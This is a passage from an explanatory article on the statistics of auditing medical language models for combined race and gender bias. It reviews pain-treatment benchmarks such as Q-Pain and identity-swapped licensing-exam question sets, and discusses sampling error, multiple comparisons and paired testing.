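Suppose a researcher has 400 separate questions and the model's true accuracy is 85% for everyone. There is no bias to find. The researcher divides the questions into equal groups and reports the gap between the best and the worst. On average, chance alone produces these gaps:

| Groups | Questions per group | Expected gap between best and worst |
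|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | about 3 points |
| 4 | 100 | about 7 points |
| 8 | 50 | about 14 points |
| 16 | 25 | about 25 points |

Going from two groups to eight leaves each group with a quarter as many questions, which doubles the sampling error of its score. With eight scores instead of two, an unusually high or low one is also more likely by chance. Together, these effects make the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores about five times as large.

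Even with no bias, a study could find a gap of 3 points by gender, 3 points by race and 7 points across the four combined groups. Combining groups averages their error rates, so splitting them further would widen the gap in nearly every dataset. Researchers often present this wider gap as evidence of intersectional bias, but it counts as evidence only if it exceeds what chance would produce with groups of those sizes. Researchers can estimate the gap due to chance by randomly assigning patients to groups of the same sizes and measuring the gap that results.

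In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures of differences between groups, including the largest gap, the ratio of best to worst and the variance. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups of equal size, and all six measures were too high on average. The inflation grew with the number of groups and occurred even when every group had the same true accuracy. They caution that this steady growth depends on the even split, so a few groups of very unequal size could produce more inflation than many equal ones.

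For the variance, they could write down the inflation exactly:

> expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance of the groups

If true accuracy is 85% in each of eight groups of 50, the true variance between groups is zero, but the measured accuracies would typically have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Ordinary bootstrap intervals did not reveal this problem. In 1,000 simulations where all groups truly performed equally, none of the 95% intervals for the variance contained zero.

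Lum and colleagues also tested a program that predicted high incomes from US census records. The standard calculation showed a clear difference between racial groups, and between age groups, in how often the program recognised high earners. After they subtracted the estimated noise, the results were consistent with no difference. White people made up 86% of the test records and the smallest racial group 0.9%, so much of the apparent disparity may have come from a few small groups.

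### Testing many pairs and picking the worst group

The eight profiles in Young and Matthews's pain audit make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher who tested every pair would expect 1.4 false alarms from a model with no bias. False alarms tend to occur in groups, because a profile whose result is unusually high or low by chance can differ from several others. If each profile had separate questions, about half of such studies would report at least one significant difference.

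The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, here lowering it from 5% to 0.18%. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80% then takes about 1,800 questions per group instead of about 900. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the comparisons share questions. Arawjo's simulations favour methods that account for this overlap, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, once a test has at least 30 items. Researchers can also need fewer questions if they choose a few comparisons before seeing the results, such as Black women against each of the other three groups.

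Singling out the combined group with the worst result is a similar kind of selection, because some group always comes last. Small groups come last more often than large ones because their scores vary more. If every group in the 1,000-question test had the same true error rate, Black women, with 60 questions, would have the highest measured error rate in about a third of such tests, compared with about one in six for White women, with 440. Black women would also have the lowest rate in about a third. If the worst combined group is different in each of several small studies, those results may all be due to chance.

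### Why interactions need about four times the data

Comparing women with men uses every question in the test, and the sampling errors of the two groups of women partly cancel out in their average. An interaction combines four separate rates, and all four errors count in full. With four equal groups of n questions and the same variance v per answer:

> sampling variance of the gender gap = v ÷ n
>
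> sampling variance of the interaction = 4v ÷ n

The margin of error on the interaction is therefore twice as wide as on the gender gap, and detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many questions. Detecting a five-point gender gap takes about 1,800 questions in all, so detecting a five-point interaction takes roughly 7,200. If the interaction is half as large as the gender gap, detecting it takes sixteen times as many questions as detecting the gap.

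Unequal group sizes increase the uncertainty further. The interaction in the 1,000-question test was 20 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 36. The data support the claim that Black women's error rate is higher than the separate effects of race and gender added together would predict, but the excess could be small or very large. When a smaller study finds no significant interaction, that is usually weak evidence that none exists.

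Rare outcomes also make estimates unreliable. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten models ambiguous descriptions of a patient with a possible eating disorder and varied details such as race and gender. The models diagnosed anorexia in 99 of 720 answers about Latine women (Latine is a gender-neutral form of Latina and Latino) and in 7 of 720 about Latine men. In the other racial groups, men received the diagnosis more often than women. The researchers estimated the interaction as an odds ratio of 53, with an interval from 23 to 121. This estimate depends heavily on the seven answers about Latine men. If there had been 14, the ratio would have roughly halved, although the rate for Latine men would have risen only from 1% to 2%. The plain percentages are therefore more informative here than the odds ratio. McCalla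 and colleagues advise readers to trust the direction of the anorexia result but not its exact size. They could not estimate the interaction for depression because no model gave that diagnosis to a White woman.

### What identity swaps gain from pairing

Because an identity swap gives every profile the same vignettes, the researcher can compare the answers case by case. Suppose a model answers 200 vignettes about a White man and then about a Black woman:

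| | Right for the Black woman | Wrong for the Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the White man | 156 | 14 |
| Wrong for the White man | 4 | 26 |

Accuracy is 85% for the White man and 80% for the Black woman. If these were 400 separate patients, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 19% of the time. McNemar's test instead compares the two answers to each vignette, and leaves out the 182 vignettes on which both were right or both were wrong. If the profile made no difference, each of the other 18 would be equally likely to favor either profile. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would then occur about 3% of the time, so the gap is significant by this test. For small tests, Arawjo recommends a slightly less conservative version, mid-p, which gives about 2%.

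At this rate of change, detecting the five-point fall takes about 275 vignettes, each shown with both profiles, instead of 900 separate questions per group. The researcher would need more vignettes if answers also changed for other reasons. If 20% of answers differed between the two profiles, close to the rate Deb Purkayastha and colleagues measured, the test would take about 620.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on public leaderboards, where different models answer the same questions. Pairing would probably reduce the number further when one model answers nearly identical vignettes. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking the sample size from a standard calculator for separate groups and reducing it to allow for the pairing.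 With three of the five formulas and programs Kotawala tried, this gives only half the number of questions needed.

Pairing also reduces, but does not eliminate, the gaps that chance produces between profiles. With 50 vignettes, eight profiles and a 9% rate of change between any two profiles, the expected gap between the best and worst profile is about 8 or 9 points, compared with 14 when each profile gets separate questions.

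Even a paired test has little power with few vignettes. With 30, at least six answers would have to change for McNemar's test to reach significance, even if they all changed in the same direction. That is a gap of 20 percentage points. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, which compared English and Polish versions of 30 cases, acknowledges this limit for its yes/no outcomes.

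### Repeated runs do not add cases

Researchers can run the same vignettes repeatedly, so identity-swap studies often report thousands of answers about a handful of cases. For example, a model might answer 15 vignettes 40 times for each of two patient profiles, repeating the same answer every time for a given vignette and profile. Suppose it gets 13 vignettes right for a White man but only 10 of those 13 right for a Black woman, and gets the other two wrong for both. It then has 520 correct answers out of 600 for the White man and 400 out of 600 for the Black woman. The difference looks overwhelming if the 1,200 answers are treated as separate patients. But the result changed on only three vignettes, and if each change were equally likely to favor either profile, all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time.

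The calculation that treats every answer as a separate patient isn't wrong about those 15 vignettes, on which the model really does worse for the Black woman. Its mistake is to suggest that the result would hold for other cases. Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty for n questions that a model answers K times each:

> variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

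More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, the same reduction as asking three times as many questions once each.

The gain from repetition is still useful, and it can be larger in paired comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually exceeded variation between questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging over runs reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Repetition therefore makes sense for an auditor who already has a good range of vignettes.

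Temperature controls the randomness in a model's replies, but setting it to zero doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model choosing between two drugs picks the right one 55% of the time for a White man and 45% of the time for a Black woman. At temperature zero it would normally pick the likelier answer every time, which is the right drug for the man and the wrong one for the woman, so the 10-point difference on that vignette would become 100 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because this can increase the variance between questions.

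Counting repeated runs of the same case as separate cases can make results look much more precise than they are. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, used 225 vignettes and 6,750 runs per model. It calculated that treating the runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so it used the vignette as the unit of analysis. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research with language models, lists this mistake as a threat to validity.

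Medical studies often have even fewer cases. A dental study, *Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology*, combined 15 vignettes with 42 patient descriptions to make 630 prompts for each model. McCalla and colleagues' 720 answers about Latine men covered ten models and many versions of the patient's background, but only three wordings of one ambiguous case. Their statistical model accounted for differences between language models, but not for race and gender mattering more in some cases than in others. The intervals therefore can't show whether the pattern would appear in a fourth description of anorexia, let alone in another disease.

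Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) handled this better in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*. They wrote four versions of each of 30 published eating disorder cases, varying the patient's gender and sexual orientation, and ran every version three times. Their analysis grouped the 360 ratings by original case. ChatGPT-4 rated men's mental quality of life somewhat lower than women's. The researchers found no significant interaction between gender and sexual orientation, but 30 cases give only weak evidence that there is none.

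Questions can also be similar without being copies. Ten vignettes about chest pain provide less information about medicine in general than ten about different complaints. Miller found that accounting for clusters of related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. When Kotawala grouped the questions of a large exam benchmark by its 14 subjects, the test couldn't reliably separate six of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten, up from four without the grouping.

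### Whether rates for tiny groups mean anything

Himmelreich and colleagues, including Lum, draw a more radical conclusion. Dividing patients by more and more attributes eventually leaves groups of one patient, where accuracy is either 0% or 100% regardless of the model. The researchers argue that a fairness measure built from such figures is meaningless, and that a useful measure must account for uncertainty from the start.

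The check for a minimum accuracy has two versions. The optimist's test starts from the assumption that the model reaches the minimum for every group until the data show otherwise, while the pessimist's test starts from the assumption that it falls short for at least one group until the data rule this out. If the model answered 21 of 25 questions correctly for a group (84%), it would pass the optimist's test for any minimum up to 96%, but the pessimist's test only up to 72%. With 840 correct out of 1,000, also 84%, the limits would be 86% and 82%. Both tests treat groups of the same absolute size alike, however small their share of the population, which avoids a weakness of subgroup fairness.

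The choice between the tests determines who is worse off when data is missing. Having little data on a group is unlikely to make a developer fail the optimist's test, and Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage data collection. In their experiments on standard datasets, scores on both tests tended to rise with more data, but a developer who suspects a problem still has an incentive to collect little. For medical advice, where a wrong answer can injure someone, the pessimist's presumption seems safer.

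The tests are flawed in their present form because they use the textbook formula for the margin of error. If a group contains one patient and the model answers correctly, the margin is zero, and even the pessimistic estimate of accuracy is 100%. Wilson's formula would put the lower limit at about 27%. Himmelreich and colleagues present the tests as illustrations and leave the correction for multiple comparisons to further work, so this flaw can be fixed and does not undermine their argument.

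Error rates for groups of a few dozen still give some information. A score of 21 out of 25 makes an accuracy below 60% unlikely, which could matter a great deal to a hospital. The measured rate is also right on average, as van Breugel and colleagues note. It misleads mainly when someone reports it without an uncertainty interval or picks it out because it is extreme.

An auditor needs about 140 questions to certify a minimum accuracy of 80% for a group with a measured accuracy of 85%. Covering all 2,592 groups in Himmelreich and colleagues' European example would take more than 350,000 questions, even if patients were spread evenly among the groups. For most of those groups, an auditor would have to report that the error rate is unknown, or estimate it partly from related groups and accept the assumptions of partial pooling.

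## Pain treatment questions: race and gender tested together

No scan or blood test measures pain, so a doctor must judge how much pain a patient is in, and bias can affect that judgement. Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which women and men reported similar pain, but 60% of the women received a painkiller compared with 67% of the men. *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which Black emergency patients were almost 40% less likely than White patients to get any pain relief. A language model could learn the same patterns from medical text, so Logé and colleagues wrote pain vignettes that vary race and gender together to test for this.

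### How Q-Pain works

A clinician wrote the vignettes, and two other physicians checked a random selection. The vignettes cover acute and chronic pain, each with and without cancer, and pain after surgery. Each ends with the question of whether the doctor should offer a particular opioid and, if so, at a low or a high dose. In the 50 test vignettes, the right answer is yes for every patient, because Logé and colleagues were looking for patients wrongly denied treatment and found clear-cut "no" cases hard to write. Q-Pain therefore can't detect whether a model recommends opioids too freely for one group.

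The researchers combined four races with two genders to make eight profiles, which gave 400 prompts. They gave each patient a first name common in that group, such as Latonya or Brett. They put three solved examples that did not mention race or gender before each vignette. The answers in these examples were "no", "yes" with a low dose, and "yes" with a high dose.

They tested GPT-3 and its smaller predecessor GPT-2, two OpenAI models that predate ChatGPT. Both models continue a text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers could record the probability of "No" as well as the answer itself. GPT-3's average probabilities of "No" were:

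| | Men | Women | Women and men together | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 25.5% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 0.7 points |
| Black | 25.4% | 26.6% | 26.0% | 1.2 points |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 26.4% | 25.7% | 1.4 points |
| White | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 0.5 points |
| All | 25.2% | 26.1% | 25.6% | 0.9 points |

Logé and colleagues report that GPT-3 was 3.6% more likely to refuse pain relief to Black patients than to White patients, and 3.6% more likely to refuse it to women than to men. Each of these relative differences equals 0.9 percentage points. GPT-3 was most likely to refuse pain relief to Black women and least likely to refuse it to White men, a relative difference of 7%, or 1.8 percentage points.

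In paired tests, 19 of the 28 differences between profiles had p-values below 0.05, and 13 of these remained significant after Bonferroni correction (threshold about 0.002). In all 13, Black, Hispanic or Asian women had the higher probability of refusal. After correction, White women did not differ significantly from men of any race, and no two groups of men differed significantly from each other.

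GPT-2's disparities mostly affected Asian men. Its probability of refusing them pain treatment was 1.8 to 4.3 percentage points higher than for Hispanic men, even after correction. Names may explain part of this gap, because both models sometimes replaced the patient's name with "Patient C", mostly when the name was Asian.

A model's answers can also depend on which name is used for a profile. In a separate test on six cases, Young and Matthews used two names for each profile. When the White man was called Greg Baker, one model, gemma3, rated the pain of the other seven profiles an average of 0.13 points higher than his on a ten-point scale. When he was called Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.01 points. Q-Pain used ten names per profile, which should average out much of the effect of individual names, but the differences it found between profiles are also small.

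### A difference in probability without a refusal

GPT-3 never gave "No" a probability above 36.6%. The researchers ran it at temperature zero, so it gave the more likely answer, "yes", for all 400 patients. If its answers were scored only on whether each patient should get an opioid, GPT-3 would have an error rate of 0% for every group.

The difference in probabilities could still matter. If GPT-3 were set to choose words in proportion to their probabilities, it would refuse pain relief in about 266 of every 1,000 questions about Black women and 248 of every 1,000 about White men. A small difference could also change the answer on a harder case, where "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely. But the results don't support the claim that GPT-3 denied Black women treatment in this test. The roughly 25% probability of "no" may also be partly due to the solved examples, a third of which had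 the answer "no".

### Black women and the additive prediction

The additive prediction adds the separate effects of race and gender to a starting point, so it depends on which starting point is used. GPT-3's average probability of "No" was 25.6% across all patients, 0.4 points higher for Black patients and 0.5 points higher for women. Starting from the overall average, the prediction for Black women is therefore 26.5%. The actual figure was 26.6%, so the interaction is 0.1 points.

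With White men as the baseline, the prediction for Black women is 25.4 + 25.3 − 24.8 = 25.9%, and the interaction is 0.7 points. This equals the gender gap among Black patients minus the gap among White patients (1.2 − 0.5). The first method gives a smaller figure because the overall averages already include Black women, and because Hispanic patients had an even larger gender gap. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares Black women with the usual pattern across four races, and the second compares them with the pattern among White patients.

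With White men as the baseline, the interaction was larger for Hispanic women, at 0.9 points, than for Black women, although Hispanic women had a slightly lower probability of refusal. The difference between Black and Hispanic women could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.3 to 0.6 points). Black women had the highest figure outright in only two of the five pain contexts.

Logé and colleagues did not test the interaction. Their 95% interval for the difference between Black and White women was 0.7 to 1.7 points, and for the difference between Black and White men it was 0.1 to 1.2 points. If the errors in these two estimates were independent, the interval for the interaction would be about 0 to 1.4 points. Rounding in the published table could shift the interaction estimate by up to 0.2 points. GPT-3 may therefore have treated Black women slightly worse than the separate effects of race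 and gender would predict when added together, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that it treated them worse than White men.

The single-attribute comparisons also showed gaps, both in the same direction as the combined result. The closest case to masking is chronic pain without cancer, where Hispanic and White patients both averaged 25.6%. Comparing those two races would have shown no gap, although the figure was 26.5% for Hispanic women and 24.6% for Hispanic men. Even there, the comparison by gender showed a gap of 0.9 points. The match between the Hispanic and White averages is also the closest of fifteen such comparisons, each with only ten vignettes, so it could easily be due to chance.

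### A study that found no difference by race or by sex

GPT-3 and GPT-2 came before developers routinely trained models to follow instructions and to respond carefully to questions about race and gender. Their results show that a model can pick up a disparity from text, but not that current models have one. In Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024), in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, a group at the hospital system Mass General Brigham tested two later models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. (This is a different Young from the one in Young and Matthews.)

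Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* describes a test based on 40 real cases of abdominal pain, back pain, headache, or muscle and joint pain from hospital notes. Researchers removed each patient's race and sex, then wrote in every combination of six racial categories and two sexes, which made 480 prompts for each model. The models rated the patient's pain and recommended treatment, and neither race nor sex influenced the recommendations.

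This design could have tested combined groups, since each model answered 40 prompts about Black women. But the abstract describes only single-attribute analyses, and neither it nor the hospital's account reports a result for any combined group. The single-attribute analyses found no disparities, but that doesn't show that combined groups were treated equally.

Suppose a model recommended a strong opioid for a third of patients in every group except Black women, whose rate was 20 points lower. With six races and two sexes, the gap between Black patients and everyone else would be 10 points, and the gap between women and men only 3.3. If the analysis treated the 480 answers as separate patients, the margin of error on the race gap would be about 11 points, and the test would fail to detect the gap more than half the time. A direct comparison of Black women with everyone else would detect the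 20-point difference about 73% of the time. Pairing the answers by case would make both comparisons more sensitive, but Young and Matthews note that the study did not pair responses by random seed or measure how often the models changed their answers to an identical prompt. They conclude that the smallest difference it could have detected is unknown.

Young and Matthews also found that when a vignette included the patient's own pain rating, such as "9/10", four models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their responses. Hospital notes often contain such ratings. If the 40 cases did, equal pain ratings across groups could come from copying and would be weak evidence against bias, though the opioid recommendations would still be informative.

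The two models' answers differed more from each other than either model's answers differed between patients. Gemini's odds of recommending a strong opioid were about twice GPT-4's. According to the abstract, Gemini was also more likely to rate pain as "severe", but according to Mass General Brigham, GPT-4 was. The abstract's odds ratio of 0.57 supports the hospital's version, because a ratio below one means "less likely".

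Another 2024 experiment, *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, did find a racial difference with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. It repeated an earlier test in which 222 medical students and trainee doctors each rated the pain of one Black and one White patient of the same sex. The researchers gave the models each trainee's age, sex and year of study and asked the models to rate the same cases. Both the models and the trainees rated Black patients' pain lower than White patients', according to *All Too Human* (2024), a report from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Asking a model to answer as a particular trainee may have led it to imitate a trainee's bias, which could explain why this result differs from that of Young and colleagues. Because the patients in each pair were the same sex, the experiment didn't test how race and gender combine.

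Finding no differences by race and gender doesn't rule out differences by other attributes. In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, a 2025 preprint, models gave low-income and unemployed patients higher risk scores but recommended opioids for them less often, even though the clinical details were identical.

### Q-Pain on newer models

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, ran Q-Pain on eight models, including GPT-4 and three trained on medical or scientific text. They called every patient "Patient D", which removed the effect of names. To avoid fairness gerrymandering, they reported all results by race and gender combined. They left out separate results for race and for gender, the opposite of the Mass General Brigham group's omission, so readers can't tell whether checking race or gender alone would have shown no bias.

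An overall test across the eight profiles found no significant difference for any model. Comparisons between pairs of profiles found some, mostly involving Hispanic women. For chronic cancer pain, Palmyra-Med was more likely to recommend medication for Hispanic women than for four other groups. Meditron, also a medical model, was less likely to recommend it for them in three contexts. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend it for them after surgery.

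These pairwise results are weak evidence. Eight models, five contexts and 28 pairs make 1,120 comparisons, and Poulain and colleagues reported no correction for multiple comparisons. At a 5% threshold, up to 56 differences could be significant by chance. The actual number of chance findings is probably lower, because the researchers seem to have used unpaired tests, which rarely detect small, consistent differences. An unpaired test of GPT-3's published figures, using the ten vignettes in each context, would have found no significant difference in any of the five contexts. The lack of an overall difference is therefore weak evidence too.

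Poulain and colleagues also compared ways of writing the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting, which uses solved examples with explanations to encourage a model to reason before it answers, generally reduced the differences between profiles, but it increased them for GPT-4 on chronic cancer pain. It also made refusals rarer. Gemma's average probability of refusal fell below 0.2%, which leaves almost no room for a difference between profiles.

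The same researchers tested four smaller models later that year. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) uses as its main measure the largest difference in refusal probability between any two profiles on each question, averaged over the questions. This measure can't show which group a model treats worst. The average would still be well above zero if the worst-treated profile varied by chance from question to question.

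Their significance tests are more informative. Four models, five contexts and three prompt styles make 60 tests. If the tests were well calibrated, about three would be significant by chance at the usual threshold, and exactly three were. All three involved Meditron, and two were in chronic pain without cancer, so the significant results are more clustered than chance alone would suggest. But those two tests used the same vignettes, so a few unusual cases could explain both.

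Poulain and colleagues then retrained the four models. Another model, Gemini, answered about 1,500 health questions that didn't mention race or gender. Each model being retrained answered the same questions twice with a profile added, and was trained to prefer the answer closer in meaning to Gemini's. After retraining, Meditron's differences were no longer significant, and the largest differences shrank for all four models. This shows that training can make answers more similar across profiles, but not that a particular group had been disadvantaged before.

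In the newest run, from November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 14 models in 17 configurations on the 50 vignettes. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Beam, which came out in October 2026. Each configuration answered every vignette three times per profile with race and gender stated, and three more times with a first name instead, though the pronouns still showed the patient's gender. The researchers compared the answers for each of the other seven profiles with those for White men on the same vignette. Their significance tests treated each vignette, rather than each answer, as one observation.

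Across the whole study, which also included six cases of their own, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. Six were significant under a weaker correction applied within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest differences in treatment came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its reasoning mode on. It offered an opioid to 84% of White men, and the rate was 10.3 points higher for Black men and 10.0 points higher for Black women. Because the two increases are nearly equal, DeepSeek was probably responding to race alone rather than to race and gender together. When a name replaced the stated race, none of the six differences was significant after correction. With reasoning off, however, DeepSeek still rated Black men's pain 0.14 points higher than White men's, compared with 0.15 when the prompt stated their race. Young and Matthews suggest that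 training may teach models to take extra care when a prompt states the patient's race, but they didn't test this.

These results don't rule out the GPT-3 pattern in newer models. Young and Matthews counted answers, whereas Logé and colleagues compared probabilities, which can reveal a preference too weak to change an answer. GPT-3's largest gap was 1.8 points. In 27 of the 34 combinations of configuration and prompt type, Young and Matthews's test could reliably detect only differences larger than that in how often a model offered an opioid. In the least sensitive combination, the difference had to be at least 8.7 points. In the other seven, the model's offers hardly varied.

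Q-Pain may also have become too easy. Nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid in at least 95% of answers about White men, so they could hardly offer one more often to any other group. The vignettes have been public since 2021, and a model that memorised them in training might give the same answer whatever the profile. Doses varied much more between models. For the same White male patients, gemma3 recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and llama3.2 in 93%, so the choice of model could affect a patient's treatment far more than any difference between profiles in this study.

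Young and Matthews did not report testing the interaction between race and gender. They published every response, so other researchers could calculate the interaction. With 50 vignettes, though, it would have to be several percentage points in most models to be distinguishable from chance.

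## Licensing exam questions with the patient's identity changed

Medical licensing exams provide thousands of questions from every part of medicine, each with one correct option, compared with Q-Pain's 50 vignettes. Researchers pick questions whose answer should not depend on who the patient is, change the patient's identity, and mark the model against the original answer key. This shows whether the model makes more mistakes after the change, as well as whether its answers differ. The exam studies here all use MedQA, a public collection whose American test set has 1,273 questions.

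### Choosing questions where identity should not matter

A question about ovarian cancer makes no sense with a male patient, so researchers have to filter the questions first, and their filters give different results. Rawat, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *DiversityMedQA*, asked GPT-4 whether changing the patient's gender or ethnicity would affect the clinical outcome. They kept 671 of the 1,273 questions for gender and 665 for ethnicity. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, filtered the same 1,273 with fixed rules and GPT-4o, and kept 801 as safe for race, sex and income alike. All 801 are therefore safe for sex by *AMQA*'s filter, but *DiversityMedQA*'s gender filter must have rejected at least 130 of them. Rawat and colleagues then removed more questions by hand, but they had no medical professionals on the team and acknowledge that some unsuitable questions may remain.

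*Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, by Ahmed and Sadka at Aston University, uses the loosest filter. It keeps every question containing "year-old", 1,129 of the 1,272 in another part of MedQA. They changed the patient's gender, race or age but kept the original answer key. They added 20 years to the age of any patient under 18, although wheezing, for example, often has different causes in toddlers and adults. They report that a manual check found the answer intact in over 95% of the rewritten questions. Even so, some of the model's "errors" may be correct answers for the new patient.

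Strict filtering may also mean that these benchmarks leave out the topics where models misuse race most. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model Claude repeated discredited race-based formulas for kidney and lung function, and a strict filter might well remove a question about kidney function in a Black patient.

### One attribute at a time

Rawat and colleagues built separate collections of 1,041 questions for gender and 1,068 for ethnicity. For gender they swapped every gendered word, and for ethnicity they added a line at the start of each question. They put each question to five models five times. No model's accuracy differed significantly by patient gender; GPT-4o, for example, scored 88.2% with female patients and 87.6% with male patients.

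Ethnicity made a clear difference to only one model, Llama3-8B. It answered 35.1% of the original questions correctly, but only 29.2% when an added line described the patient as African. Accuracy was 36.1% when the line said "Caucasian", so the drop was not caused simply by adding a line. Rawat and colleagues report a z-score of 6.4 for the drop, which is consistent with counting all five runs of each question as separate cases. Counting each question once gives about 2.9, which is still unlikely to be chance. But 35% is not far above guessing on multiple-choice questions, so this result is weak evidence about models that people would use for medical advice.

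Neither collection changes ethnicity and gender together. The ethnicity questions include Black women where the original question was about a woman, but those questions differ from the ones about Black men, and the published results average over both.

In the Aston study, Ahmed and Sadka tested Mistral 7B, a small open model. It scored 42.7% on the original questions, 40.2% when the patient's gender was changed, 40.6% when race was changed and 38.7% when age was changed. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Ahmed and Sadka concluded that the model is demographically stable.

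The design can't support that conclusion for gender, because Ahmed and Sadka compared the original questions with edited versions in which men became women and women became men. Suppose Mistral did 10 points worse on women and half the patients were women. It would lose 10 points on questions changed from a man to a woman and gain 10 on those changed from a woman to a man, so its average score would not change. The race comparison similarly pools four ethnicities. No test in the study compares women with men or Black patients with White patients.

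A further analysis in the same study classes 330 of the 1,272 original questions (26%) as ones Mistral answered correctly, about what guessing would achieve with four options. The edits changed hardly any of these answers and turned no wrong answers into right ones. This stability is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that picked the same letter every time would produce nearly the same figures.

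Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) built a similar benchmark, Counterfactual Patient Variations. Xiao and colleagues say it changes a single attribute, such as "male" to "female". If so, it doesn't test combined groups either.

One exam study, by Deb Purkayastha and colleagues, crosses race and gender but doesn't report accuracy for each profile, so nobody can calculate an additive prediction from its results. Its headline rate of changed answers is 20.3%, but the rates for its six models average 36%. These two figures should match because each model had the same number of comparisons, so the headline rate needs checking.

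### Background text written to cause errors

Xiao and colleagues thought that swapping one word was too weak a test, so they surrounded each identity with a social background. They removed the identity from each of the 801 vignettes and produced six new versions: White and Black, male and female, high-income and low-income. That makes 4,806 variants. Language models did most of the work in three steps:

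1. A generator, GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, writes three sentences about the patient's circumstances. Its instructions contain the correct answer and a direction. A "favorable" background should make the right answer more likely. An "unfavorable" one should make a wrong answer more likely, if possible by hinting at one of the wrong options.
2. A second model works these sentences into the vignette, with orders to preserve the medical facts.
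3. GPT-4o-mini answers the result. If its answer is the same as for the neutral vignette, the generator tries again, up to three attempts in all.

When GPT-4.1 generated the question variants, 13.3% of those with a Black patient changed GPT-4o-mini's answer on the first attempt. The second and third attempts added 11.4% and 5.2%, so retrying more than doubled the number of variants that changed the answer. People with AI or medical training then reviewed every variant and edited fewer than 100.

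The published example concerns a 67-year-old man who develops hearing loss after chemotherapy for bladder cancer. The question is how the drug that caused the hearing loss attacks the cancer, and the correct answer is by cross-linking DNA. In one version he is White, heterosexual and well informed, lives in an affluent suburb and attends a nationally recognised cancer centre. In the other he is Black and bisexual, lives in a low-income area, attends a community clinic, is confused about his treatment, and could not get certain standard regimens because of his insurance. GPT-4o answered the first version correctly but wrongly chose "generation of free radicals" for the second.

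Xiao and colleagues count this as a race pair, although it also changes sexual orientation, wealth and place of care. The remark about insurance matters medically, because answering the question requires inferring which drug the man received, and the text suggests it may not have been the usual one.

The resulting accuracy gaps are much larger than those from plain swaps:

| Model | Comparison | Counterfactual Patient Variations | AMQA |
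|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Men and women | 0.5 points | 16.9 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | White and Black | 1.1 points | 20.1 points |
| GPT-4o | Men and women | 1.5 points | 14.1 points |
| GPT-4o | White and Black | 4.2 points | 18.7 points |

Counterfactual Patient Variations is not public, so Xiao and colleagues had to compare its published results with results on their own questions. Some of the contrast may come from the difference in questions.

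They also tested five newer models. GPT-4.1 had the smallest gaps, from 10.9 points for gender to 14.9 for race, and Qwen-Max had the largest, from 24.7 to 29.1. All these gaps were significant by McNemar's test. GPT-4o-mini, the model the generator was meant to mislead, had gaps of 32 to 43 points. The team later renamed the benchmark FairMedQA and extended the test to twelve models, which had gaps of 3 to 19 points.

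Xiao and colleagues treat the larger gaps as evidence that their benchmark is better at detecting bias. It does detect a real weakness, since a few sentences of social background can lead a capable model to a wrong answer. But text written to mislead should lower accuracy for any patient. GPT-4.1 answered 16.2% of the race pairs correctly only for the White patient, and the 14.9-point gap implies that it answered about 1.3% correctly only for the Black patient. The generator was instructed to produce this kind of lopsided result. A simple control would swap the two race labels but keep the backgrounds. If the model were then as accurate for a Black man at the famous cancer centre as it had been for the White man, the gap would be due to the background rather than race.

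The backgrounds often give one patient several disadvantages at once. Because there are no versions that add each disadvantage separately, the combined effect can't be compared with the sum of the individual effects.

### Sexual orientation and religion inserted together

Testoni and Calixto (2026) added attributes separately and together in *Calibrated?*. Their design allows a test of additivity in medical question answering, with many more questions than the pain studies had, but they did not test race or gender.

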